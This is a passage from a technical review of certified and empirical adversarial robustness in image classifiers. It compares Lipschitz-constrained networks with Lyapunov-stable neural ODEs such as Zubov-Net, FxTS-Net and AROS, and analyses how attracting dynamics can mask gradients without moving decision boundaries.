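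Let m be the margin between the highest class score and the runner-up. If an attacker changes the image by a vector of length r, the list of scores changes by a vector e of length at most Lr. The margin over class j changes by e_y - e_j, where y is the predicted class. This is the dot product of e with a vector that has 1 in position y, -1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the margin can shrink by at most √2 Lr. The prediction can't change if

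r < m/(√2 L).

This safe radius is larger than the m/(2L) that Ehrhardt and colleagues use, because they allow for both scores changing by Lr at once.

Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 1.2 and 0.9. The margin is 0.3 and the safe radius is about 0.212. The image is safe from every attack of length 36/255 (about 0.141), but one of length 72/255 (about 0.282) might succeed. Multiplying all the scores by 10 wouldn't increase the radius, because it would also multiply L by 10.

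Calculating this radius takes one ordinary run of the network, whereas FI-ODE checks 41 million grid states. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate proves a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified image only if the network also classifies it correctly.

Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually estimated by multiplying the constants of all the layers, which often gives a bound too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024. Even with a constant of 1, an image's safe radius is small if its top two scores are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues describe training losses that add a penalty whenever an image's margin is below √2 Lε, which pushes its safe radius up towards ε.

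### Certified accuracy and its price

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare a new design with earlier networks that have a known Lipschitz constant. The table combines their CIFAR-10 figures with FI-ODE's result. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three l2 limits. AOL uses almost orthogonal layers, and BRONet uses orthogonal ones.

| Network | Year | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
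|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 2021 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| FI-ODE | 2022 | 78.34% | 42.27% | – | – |
| AOL | 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

CPL's certified accuracy was 22 points higher than FI-ODE's at the same perturbation limit. Its clean accuracy was the same, and its proof took far less computation. FI-ODE was the best of the ODE-based designs that Huang and colleagues compared, but they didn't include CPL.

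LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image features and an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries. To keep each matrix orthogonal, training updates it with the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, but LipNeXt isn't a neural ODE. The "extra images" come from an image generator.

Certified networks now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The normally trained network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, 16 points more than CPL but only 2 points more than the best LipNeXt. That LipNeXt has 512 million weights and needed the synthetic images, so narrowing the gap took more computation and data. Designers can also trade clean accuracy for larger safe radii. AOL is 13 points less accurate on clean images than the LipNeXt trained without extra images, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 6 points higher.

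Sherry and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy more directly, by comparing their non-expansive network with a similar unconstrained one on CIFAR-10. The non-expansive network classified 84.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.2% for the unconstrained one, which had almost twice as many weights. That difference in size may explain some of the gap. Averaged over a range of l2 perturbation limits, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 23.4% for the non-expansive network, 14.2% for the unconstrained one and 30.4% for the unconstrained one with adversarial training. They did not report certified accuracy.

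The certificates also cover only small changes. The largest limit in the table is 108/255, or about 0.42, which is below the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

Clean and certified accuracy are both lower on harder datasets. Trained with extra images, LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-100 and certified 55.2% at 36/255. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with two billion weights had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and certified 41.2% at the same limit. A separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for an l2 limit of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certified 22.4%.

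## Zubov-Net and other designs that learn each class's basin

FI-ODE can be used to prove that a state never leaves the region of the correct class, but the shape of that region is fixed before training. Luo and colleagues argue that a fixed region constrains the dynamics too much or too little, which lowers clean accuracy or robustness. Their 2025 design, Zubov-Net, learns a region for each class and trains the ODE so that the region matches the class's basin of attraction. Zubov-Net did better than the earlier stable designs they tested, but AutoAttack with a large perturbation limit reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91% to 7%.

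### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function may identify only part of a basin. For dz/dt = z - z³, the function (z - 1)²/2 measures how far a state is from the equilibrium at 1. It decreases along every trajectory in the interval from 0 to 2, which proves that those states flow to 1. The true basin contains every positive number, but the interval can't grow further because it is symmetric around 1 and would include negative numbers.

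The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a condition that identifies the whole basin. It uses a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, approaches 1 at the edge of the basin and satisfies

dW/dt = -Φ(z)(1 - W)

along every trajectory. Φ is a chosen function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The basin is then exactly the set of states where W is below 1.

Substituting W = 1 - exp(-V) turns the equation into dV/dt = -Φ, so V(z) is the integral of Φ over time along the trajectory from z to the equilibrium. This integral is finite inside the basin and grows without limit towards the basin's edge.

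In the example, choosing Φ = (1 - z²)² gives W = 1 - z exp((1 - z²)/2) for positive z. W is 0.27 at z = 0.5, 0.92 at z = 0.05 and 1 at z = 0, where the basin ends.

### Lyapunov functions as the classifier

Zubov-Net has a ResNet18 feature extractor and an ODE whose f doesn't depend on time. It replaces the usual final layer with a function Wᵢ for each class. Each class also has a point cᵢ that should become its equilibrium, and these points are widely separated, like SODEF's class vectors.

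A single network computes all the functions Vᵢ, taking the state and cᵢ as inputs. It is convex in the state, so Vᵢ rises in every direction from cᵢ. The model predicts the class with the smallest Wᵢ, and each class's probability is proportional to (1/Wᵢ) − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose W is 0.1 for the correct class and 0.9 for each of the nine others. The correct class then has a probability of 50% if α = 0 and 83% if α = 0.9.

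Training combines three main losses:

- The classification loss is the cross-entropy of these probabilities.
- The consistency loss is the squared difference between the two sides of Zubov's equation. Training evaluates it at points along each trajectory, then takes five gradient steps from each point to find states that violate the equation more.
- The separation loss takes points on the boundary of one class's region and raises the other classes' functions there, which pushes the regions apart.

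The algorithm finds the boundary points by searching outwards from cᵢ in many directions at once. For example, if W = 1 - exp(-s²) at distance s and the boundary is at W = 0.9, the search tries s = 1, where W is 0.63, and then s = 2, where W is 0.98. It then steps back half as far, to s = 1.5, where W is 0.895. Because W always rises with distance from cᵢ, the search can't miss the boundary.

An ordinary linear classifier also contributes to the loss during training, but Zubov-Net doesn't use it for predictions.

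### A guarantee whose condition can't hold

Luo and colleagues prove that if the consistency loss is zero, no change to the image shorter than

(1 - W_y(z(0)))/(L_h L_W)

can move the final state out of the correct class's region. Here y is the correct class, and L_h and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. If W_y is 0.2 and the two constants multiply to 100, the safe radius is 0.008. The paper doesn't report these constants or any certified accuracy.

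The consistency loss settled at about 0.03 in training, and it can't reach zero, though the paper doesn't make this argument. Vᵢ is a network's output, so it is finite at every state, and Wᵢ = 1 - exp(-Vᵢ) is always below 1. Taken literally, this makes every class's region the whole state space. But a state can't flow to ten different equilibria, so Zubov's equation can't hold for all ten functions.

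In practice, the boundary search has to use some level ρ below 1. A region where Wᵢ < ρ could still lie entirely inside the true basin, but the equation would have to hold throughout that region. The numerator of the safe radius would also shrink to ρ - W_y(z(0)).

### Results under gradient-based attacks

Luo and colleagues compared Zubov-Net with an ordinary ResNet18, an ordinary neural ODE and four stable designs: SODEF, LyaNet, FxTS-Net and Proj-NODE. Proj-NODE corrects the velocity whenever a learned Lyapunov function would otherwise fail to decrease. They tested the models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used an integration time of 1 and the DOPRI5 solver, with a tolerance of 0.1 in training and 0.001 in testing.

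The attacks were FGSM, PGD, APGD, Jitter and BIM, which works like PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point nearby. The iterative attacks took ten steps, each an eighth of the perturbation limit. The table gives averages over eight kinds of noise, and over all five attacks at l-infinity limits of 8/255 and 16/255. FxTS-Net had the second-highest average under attack on every dataset.

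| Dataset | Network | Clean | Noise | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 97.03% | 83.14% | 65.61% |
| SVHN | FxTS-Net | 96.92% | 85.24% | 71.01% |
| SVHN | Zubov-Net | 97.36% | 86.24% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 91.11% | 73.67% | 40.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | FxTS-Net | 88.52% | 76.66% | 50.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 78.59% | 57.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 70.44% | 28.12% | 18.37% |
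| CIFAR-100 | FxTS-Net | 70.20% | 30.78% | 22.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Zubov-Net | 71.54% | 33.66% | 22.78% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet18 | 51.37% | 29.32% | 10.38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FxTS-Net | 49.44% | 30.96% | 13.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Zubov-Net | 53.65% | 33.23% | 13.91% |

Zubov-Net had the highest average accuracy under noise and attack on all four datasets, without losing clean accuracy relative to ResNet18. Its lead over FxTS-Net under attack was 6 points on CIFAR-10 but less than half a point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Luo and colleagues suggest that basins become harder to separate as the number of classes grows.

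These attacks were too weak to measure the robustness of SODEF and LyaNet, and they show the same signs of weakness here. On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation limit lowered Zubov-Net's accuracy under PGD only from 59.94% to 59.37%, and single-step FGSM was stronger than PGD at both limits. At 8/255, BIM left 75.01% accuracy, 15 points more than PGD, although the two attacks are nearly identical.

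Zubov-Net's robustness probably doesn't come from the adaptive solver. SONet's apparent robustness to PGD disappeared with fixed-step solvers, but Zubov-Net still scored 56.21% under APGD with Euler's method, compared with 58.42% with DOPRI5 at the stricter tolerance.

Most of Zubov-Net's measured gain over the ordinary neural ODE came from its new classifier rather than from matching the basins. Averaged over five kinds of noise and the five attacks at 8/255, the ordinary neural ODE scored 58.2% on CIFAR-10. A Zubov-Net trained without the consistency and separation losses scored 64.5%, and the full version scored 67.1%.

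In another test, Luo and colleagues omitted the separation loss and let W fall faster than Zubov's equation prescribes. W then fell about twice as fast on average, but clean accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 89.8%, and average accuracy under noise and attack dropped from 65.7% to 64.3%. This fits their argument that imposing more stability isn't always better, although the attacks were too weak to confirm it.

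### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

Luo and colleagues also included Zubov-Net and Proj-NODE in the comparison that exposed LyaNet's weakness. They ran it only on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, using the transfer attack VNI, Square Attack and AutoAttack. They also trained a version of Zubov-Net with TRADES and compared it with three other adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Clean | VNI | Square | AutoAttack |
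|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 90.03% | 19.70% | 16.89% | 3.31% |
| LyaNet | 88.34% | 22.87% | 16.15% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 23.11% | 24.91% | 6.84% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 87.42% to 87.90% | 55.17% to 57.11% | 37.21% to 45.33% | 12.25% to 25.13% |
| Zubov-Net with TRADES | 88.81% | 58.43% | 47.24% | 25.81% |

Without adversarial training, Zubov-Net's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.5 points higher than LyaNet's. But AutoAttack made Zubov-Net misclassify nearly 90% of the images it had classified correctly under PGD at the same perturbation limit. Zubov-Net may keep more accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255, but there seem to be no AutoAttack results at that limit.

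With TRADES, Zubov-Net scored 0.7 points higher under AutoAttack than the best of the three other adversarially trained networks. Even if the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each score would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this lead could be due to chance. SODEF's much larger gains disappeared under better transfer attacks.

The paper calls AutoAttack an adaptive attack, but AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks not designed for this defence. An adaptive attack could avoid computing gradients through the ODE solver, because if the regions match the basins, the region containing z(0) already determines the class. The attacker could change the image to raise W_y at z(0) and lower another class's function there, then run the resulting image through the full network. No one outside the team seems to have retested Zubov-Net.

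### ASODE: cleaning the image before classifying it

In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed ASODE, which applies an ODE directly to the image. The ODE is meant to move an attacked image back to the clean one before it goes to an ordinary classifier.

They make three criticisms of SODEF. The first is that its f doesn't depend on time, which makes it a special case but is not in itself a weakness. The second is that Lyapunov stability may preserve a disturbance instead of removing it, but SODEF's designers use the term to mean asymptotic stability. The third, which is more serious, is that the ODE may stabilise the wrong answer if the extractor produces the wrong features.

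Letting f change with time raises the problem that SONet's proof does not account for. Li and colleagues address it by proving that the equation is stable if f changes slowly enough and the equation is exponentially stable whenever the time in f is held fixed, whatever its value.

Training therefore penalises fast changes in f and adds penalties like SODEF's. The ODE also learns to return the clean versions of randomly perturbed images. As printed, both Jacobian penalties use the absolute values of the diagonal entries, so an unstable entry of 10 gets the same penalty as -10. The denoising loss would have to favour negative entries.

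A deeper problem is that the main theorem assumes every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, while the paper also assumes that each clean image lies within a small solid ball of other clean images. Together, these assumptions require such equilibria to fill the ball, which SODEF's designers had already proved impossible.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
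| MNIST, 0.3 | Classifier without ODE | 99.45% | 9.87% | 0.36% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SODEF | 99.44% | 63.36% | 45.25% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ASODE | 99.44% | 65.13% | 46.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Classifier without ODE | 95.20% | 47.54% | 3.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | SODEF | 95.00% | 68.05% | 55.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | ASODE | 95.16% | 69.94% | 57.35% |

ASODE beats the SODEF figures by less than 2 points, and those figures are probably copied. Its gain over the classifier without an ODE is much larger, but depends on whether PGD worked properly through the ODE.

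The main experiments include no transfer, gradient-free or adaptive attacks. A simple transfer test would be to feed the whole network the images that reduced the classifier to 3.18%. The only outside test of ASODE seems to be in the AROS experiments below, which used it to detect unfamiliar images.

### FxTS-Net: reaching the answer by a fixed time

LyaNet makes the loss decay exponentially, so the state gets closer to its target but never quite reaches it. In FxTS-Net, Luo and colleagues require it to arrive by a deadline. They define V as half the squared distance to a target state and train the network to satisfy

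dV/dt ≤ -α₁V^(1 + 1/μ) - α₂V^(1 - 1/μ), with μ > 1.

The first term dominates when V is large and the second when V is small. Together they bring V to zero by time μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)) from any starting state.

The case μ = 2 and α₁ = α₂ = π shows why. If the condition holds with equality, substituting √V = tan θ gives dθ/dt = -π/2. The angle θ starts below π/2, so it reaches zero before time 1. V reaches zero in 0.5 units of time if it starts at 1, and in 0.9994 if it starts at 1,000,000.

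The algorithm finds the target for a training image by taking three gradient steps from z(T) to reduce the classification loss. It then checks the condition along trajectories with randomly disturbed features.

The theory requires states to reach an equilibrium in finite time, which conflicts with the paper's assumption that f has a finite Lipschitz constant. Under that assumption, two different trajectories can never meet, so a moving state can't reach an equilibrium in finite time, where it would meet the trajectory of a state already resting there. A network with such an f can only approximate finite-time convergence.

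For an attacked input, the theorem guarantees only that the state gets close to the target by a certain time. How close it gets depends on the size of the attack and the Lipschitz constants of V, f and the feature extractor. Luo and colleagues don't report these constants.

The original tests of FxTS-Net used FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD. On CIFAR-10, FxTS-Net had 83.79% clean accuracy and LyaNet had 82.47%. At l-infinity 8/255, FxTS-Net scored 62.63% under FGSM, 63.97% under PGD and 60.52% under APGD. An ordinary ResNet18 scored 62.42% under the same PGD attack, so these results are weak evidence of robustness. BIM was an even weaker attack, leaving FxTS-Net with 80.85% accuracy at 8/255 and 80.04% at 16/255.

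Luo and colleagues ran no transfer, gradient-free or adaptive attacks in the FxTS-Net paper. They later retrained FxTS-Net as a baseline for Zubov-Net but left it out of the AutoAttack comparison. No one outside the team seems to have retested FxTS-Net.

### AROS: detecting unfamiliar images

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) uses stable dynamics to detect out-of-distribution images instead of classifying images. Its design, AROS, decides whether an image belongs to the kind of data the network learned from. An attacker tries to make familiar images look unfamiliar, or unfamiliar images look familiar.

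AROS starts with an adversarially trained feature extractor. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and samples unlikely points from these distributions to represent unfamiliar images. An ODE trained with SODEF's penalties then sends the real features and the sampled ones to separate stable equilibria. A final layer with perpendicular weight vectors turns the result into a score. In the printed loss, the penalty on the Jacobian's diagonal has the opposite sign to SODEF's. This would reward instability, but it is probably a misprint.

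The table compares AROS with RODEO, the best earlier detector under PGD on both of these tasks. Both are measured by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. PGD took 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Detector | Clean | PGD-1000 | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
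|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 61.5% | 29.0% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | AROS | 74.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% |

These attacks were much more thorough than the ten-step attacks on Zubov-Net, and AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Adaptive AutoAttack adjusts its search automatically but isn't designed for a particular defence.

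Mirzaei and Mathis also replaced AROS's stability loss with ordinary cross-entropy, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. AUROC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 17.6%, although the extractor was still adversarially trained. With the stability loss and a normally trained extractor, AUROC was 56.7%. Nearly all the measured robustness therefore depends on the stability loss, so it matters whether that loss makes the detector robust or merely hinders the attacks.

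A transfer attack could help distinguish the two by computing attacked images on the cross-entropy version, which PGD can clearly fool, and testing them on AROS. The main experiments don't include one. The same kind of test removed SODEF's advantage in classification, and AROS uses SODEF's penalties.

Mirzaei and Mathis also turned earlier classifiers into detectors, using three standard scoring methods. When the detectors had to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images under PGD-1000, the best AUROC from any of the three methods was 65.3% for SODEF, 56.3% for ASODE, 27.8% for an adversarially trained network and 14.2% for an ordinary neural ODE. This outside test favours the stable designs, but its attack relies on gradients, and it measures detection instead of classification. No one outside the team seems to have retested AROS.

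### Stable dynamics on graphs

Similar designs classify the nodes of a graph, such as articles linked by citations, where an attacker can add nodes or change links. *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* argues that Lyapunov stability alone doesn't necessarily make such a network robust, and reports the best results from combining it with energy-conserving Hamiltonian dynamics, in a design called HANG. *Lyapunov Stable Graph Neural Flow* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the velocity so that a learned energy decreases, much as Proj-NODE does. On the citation dataset Cora, this correction raised a diffusion-based network's accuracy under white-box PGD from 36.02% to 70.01%, compared with 67.69% for HANG. HANG did better under black-box PGD on the larger PubMed dataset, scoring 81.81% against 74.18% for the best corrected network. In one white-box test on a third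 citation dataset, Citeseer, a corrected network was slightly more accurate under attack (75.35%) than on clean data (74.56%), so that attack evidently failed. Chu and colleagues ran black-box attacks but none designed to target their correction step. The two papers share authors, so the comparison isn't an independent test of HANG, and no one outside these teams seems to have retested either design.

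## Why attracting dynamics can hide gradients without moving the decision boundary

SODEF, LyaNet and Zubov-Net all kept far more accuracy under direct PGD than under transfer attacks. Attracting dynamics alone can produce this pattern, because they can make the output almost insensitive to small changes in the image without changing any predictions, so the same adversarial examples still exist.

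### An example with two attractors

The equation dz/dt = z - z³, with attracting equilibria at -1 and 1, is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a classifier predicts one class if z(T) is positive and the other if it is negative, and write z₀ for the starting state z(0). Substituting u = 1/z² turns the equation into du/dt = 2 - 2u, so the gap between u and 1 shrinks by a factor of exp(-2T). Converting back to z gives

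z(T) = z₀ exp(T) / √(1 + z₀²(exp(2T) - 1)).

The derivative with respect to z₀ is the factor by which the flow multiplies a very small disturbance, and also the attacker's gradient:

dz(T)/dz₀ = exp(T) / (1 + z₀²(exp(2T) - 1))^(3/2).

| Starting state z₀ | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.00036 | 0.000000016 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.045 | 0.0000021 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |

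At 0.5 the gradient shrinks toward zero as T grows, while at the boundary it grows as exp(T). But z(T) always has the same sign as z₀, because the solution multiplies z₀ by a positive factor. To change the prediction for a state at 0.5, an attacker has to push it below 0 whether T is 0, 5 or 10, so the flow doesn't make the classifier any harder to fool.

As T grows, the slope becomes concentrated near the decision boundary. Its average over the interval from z₀ = -1 to z₀ = 1 stays at 1, because z(T) also goes from -1 to 1. At T = 1, the slope exceeds 1 at all states within 0.39 of the boundary. That distance shrinks to 0.035 at T = 5 and 0.0013 at T = 10. An attack that starts outside this strip gets almost no signal from the output until it has nearly crossed the boundary.

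Trained networks can show the same pattern. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two small neural ODEs to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They mapped how strongly the flow stretched the neighbourhood of each starting point. In both networks, the stretching was strongest along a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary.

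A short integration time T doesn't rule out the problem, because a network can learn a large f, and multiplying f by 10 has the same effect as multiplying T by 10.

### When small gradients stop an attack

A small gradient doesn't necessarily stop PGD. Under an l-infinity limit, PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so an entry of 0.000000016 moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1. Under an l2 limit, Huang and colleagues divided the gradient by its length, so its overall size doesn't affect the step either. In the example, the derivative is positive everywhere, so with exact arithmetic an attack that starts at 0.5 and takes steps of 0.05 crosses the boundary on its eleventh step, even at T = 10.

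FAB depends on the gradient's size because it treats the classifier as linear near the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the slope. From z₀ = 0.5, the true distance is 0.5, but dividing z(T) by the slope gives 1.3 at T = 1 and about 2,750 at T = 5. This overestimate may be why FAB failed on SODEF at T = 5, where both APGD attacks still worked.

For sign-based attacks to fail, something else has to go wrong. One possibility is that the loss saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

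(p_y - 1)∇s_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇sᵢ

where s is a class score, p is the probability computed from the scores and y is the correct class. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class leads by about 17, and the first term disappears. The other terms survive longer. With two classes and a lead of 100, the wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a 32-bit number can still just represent. Multiplying it by the flow's derivative of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ gives a number too small to represent, so the computer stores zero and PGD doesn't move. Neither factor would have done this alone.

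*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, measured this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence that isn't a neural ODE. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which can't change any prediction, made PGD much more effective.

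Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse rounding errors in the same gradient. To reduce them, they divide the scores by the current gap between the top two and multiply them by a constant chosen to minimise the error before computing the loss. This corrects the loss calculation but can't restore information that the ODE has already removed.

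Rounding can also affect the state itself. At T = 10, the exact solution from z₀ = 0.5 is within 0.000000003 of 1, too close for 32-bit numbers to distinguish from 1. Every starting state above about 0.18 therefore ends at exactly 1. Black-box attacks such as SPSA and Square compare the outputs for slightly different images, and these outputs would be identical. Backpropagation could still return the correct tiny slope, since it multiplies the derivatives of the individual steps instead of subtracting outputs.

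Croce and colleagues found a closely similar effect in a defence that doesn't use an ODE. Before classifying an image, the defence adjusts it to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. This leaves the decision boundary unchanged, apart from rare numerical errors, but it flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for PGD and Square. The designers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6%, the same as for the static model without the adjustment.

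### Errors from running the equation backwards

Solver error can also make an attack fail. Adaptive step sizes can disturb the gradient, as the SONet experiments suggested, but attracting dynamics cause a separate problem for the adjoint method. The original adjoint method saves memory by discarding the forward trajectory and reconstructing it by solving the equation backwards from z(T). This turns attraction into repulsion, so small errors grow exponentially.

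*ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) illustrates this with dz/dt = -100z, starting from 1 and running for one unit of time. Solving the equation forwards is easy, but solving it forwards and then backwards to within 1% takes about 200,000 steps. With -10,000 in place of -100, even 64-bit arithmetic can't recover the starting state. The paper shows that the error in the resulting gradients can be as large as the gradients themselves, and that adaptive step sizes don't solve the problem. In one of its CIFAR-10 experiments, training with such gradients diverged in the first epoch.

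The two-attractor example behaves the same way. If z(10) has rounded to exactly 1, the backward solution stays at 1 instead of returning to 0.5. The method then computes a derivative of exp(-20), or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is an eighth of the true value. If z(10) is instead the next 32-bit floating-point number above 1, the reconstructed state diverges to infinity before it reaches time 0.

A derivative that is eight times too small still has the right sign in one dimension, but in many dimensions such errors can change the gradient's direction. Gholami and colleagues avoid them by saving selected states during the forward pass and recomputing the steps between them. *Weight-Parameterization in Continuous Time Deep Neural Networks for Surrogate Modeling* (2025) recommends the same approach for equations whose disturbances decay quickly. An attacker can also use this approach, since it changes only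 how the attack computes the gradient.

### Correct gradients that point the wrong way

Attracting dynamics can also hide gradients without any rounding or solver error. The overall size of the gradient doesn't affect PGD, but the relative sizes of its components do, and an attracting flow can shrink the component useful to the attack fastest.

Suppose the state has a second coordinate w that follows dw/dt = -w, and the class depends on the sign of the score z(T) + 0.1w(T). At z₀ = 0.5 and T = 10, the score's derivative is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ with respect to z₀ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ with respect to w₀, about 275 times larger. A normalised gradient step therefore moves w₀ about 275 times as far as z₀. But changing w₀ by 1 shifts the score by only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the step does little to help the attack, which needs to change z₀.

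An l-infinity attack on pixels has the same difficulty. Most pixels affect both coordinates, and a pixel's effect on w will usually determine the sign of its gradient.

### What the measurements show

Published tests only partly separate these causes. A CW attack on SONet succeeded while a PGD attack failed, which suggests that the gradients through the solver were still usable, at least with a margin loss. The SONet equation that was tested also had no damping, so strong attraction can't explain why PGD failed.

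On SODEF, by contrast, APGD was almost equally ineffective with the cross-entropy and margin losses at T = 8 on CIFAR-10. The margin loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so an overconfident final layer can't fully explain this. Rounding inside the ODE, solver error and misleading gradient directions all remain possible causes.

A tester could simply measure the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, as Croce and Hein did for their CIFAR-10 example. No one seems to have published this figure for a stable neural ODE. A tester could also compute the gradient for the same image in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and with the forward trajectory either saved or reconstructed. If the gradient's direction changed, the cause would be rounding or solver error. If all the versions agreed and the attack still failed, the flow itself would probably be producing gradients that point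 in the wrong direction for the attack.

### Contraction shrinks the classes too

Global contraction differs in having only one attracting point and no basin boundaries. The equation dz/dt = -z multiplies every distance by exp(-T) over time T. Suppose the two classes start at -1 and 1 and an attack can move a state by 0.1. At T = 5, the classes are 0.0135 apart and the attack moves the final state by 0.00067. The distance between the classes is 20 times the attack's reach both at the start and at the end.

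As with CH-NODE, the final layer can undo the shrinking with weights exp(5), or about 148, times as large. If the weights stay fixed, contraction divides both the score margin and the Lipschitz constant by 148, so the safe radius still doesn't change.

Running a contracting equation for too long also destroys information, because rounding eventually makes the converging states identical. With an equilibrium at 1, states that start at 0 and 2 both round to 1 by about T = 18 in 32-bit arithmetic, so no final layer can then tell the classes apart.

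Kuehn and Wöhrer observed the final layer compensating in this way. They added a penalty on the flow's stretching over the whole interval from 0 to 10. In their first network, stretching fell by a similar amount almost everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the regions assigned to each class were almost identical to those without the penalty. The penalty didn't cover the final layer, whose weights adjusted to the smaller distances.

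Penalising stretching only up to time 2 widened the strip of low-confidence predictions around the boundary. Mistakes near the boundary would then be less confident, which could help a system that rejects uncertain inputs. But a wider strip doesn't mean the boundary is farther from the data, and the experiment did not measure accuracy under attack.

### When the dynamics could really help

Contraction can improve robustness if it acts mainly in directions that don't separate the classes. Suppose the state has two coordinates, a and b. The classes lie at a = -1 and a = 1, both with b = 0, and the classifier uses the sign of a + 3b. Without the ODE, an attacker who starts at a = 1 needs to move the state by only 0.32, mostly along b. If the ODE leaves a unchanged and multiplies b by exp(-5), the decision boundary for the initial state moves to a + 0.02b = 0, and the attacker needs to move that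 state by almost 1.

Training could still reverse this gain by giving b a weight of 445 instead of 3. To preserve it, the designer has to limit the final layer's weights or train against attacks that exploit b. The designer also has to know which directions separate the classes, and a condition that treats all directions alike doesn't provide that information.

With several attractors, a real gain requires basin boundaries that are farther from the data. Suppose one class has features at -1 and the other at 0.2, and the static model puts its boundary at 0. The second class is then only 0.2 from the boundary. The equation

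dz/dt = -(z + 1)(z + 0.4)(z - 0.2)

has stable equilibria at both classes and an unstable one at -0.4, halfway between them. Run for long enough, it moves the boundary to -0.4, so both classes are 0.6 away. The first class loses some safety, but the smallest distance triples. The gain comes entirely from the position of the unstable equilibrium. Making the stable ones attract more strongly would add nothing.

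### The feature extractor decides how far the attacker can go

These distances are all between features, while the attacker changes pixels. Kang and colleagues assume in their analysis of SODEF that the feature extractor is continuous and never maps two different images to the same features. Neither property limits how much the extractor can magnify a change to an image, since an extractor that multiplies every pixel by 1,000 has both.

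Even a feature extractor that magnifies distances only modestly can let an attack cross the decision boundary. Suppose z₀ is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 0.02. This extractor stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of at most about 1.1. Yet an attack that lowers every value by 8/255 shifts z₀ by 1.93, from 0.5 to -1.43. The two-attractor equation then carries the state to -1, which gives the wrong answer the same confidence as a right one.

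In this classifier, the decision boundary is the set of images where h(x) = 0, whatever the integration time. An attacker can therefore ignore the ODE and attack h directly.

### Tests for a stable classifier

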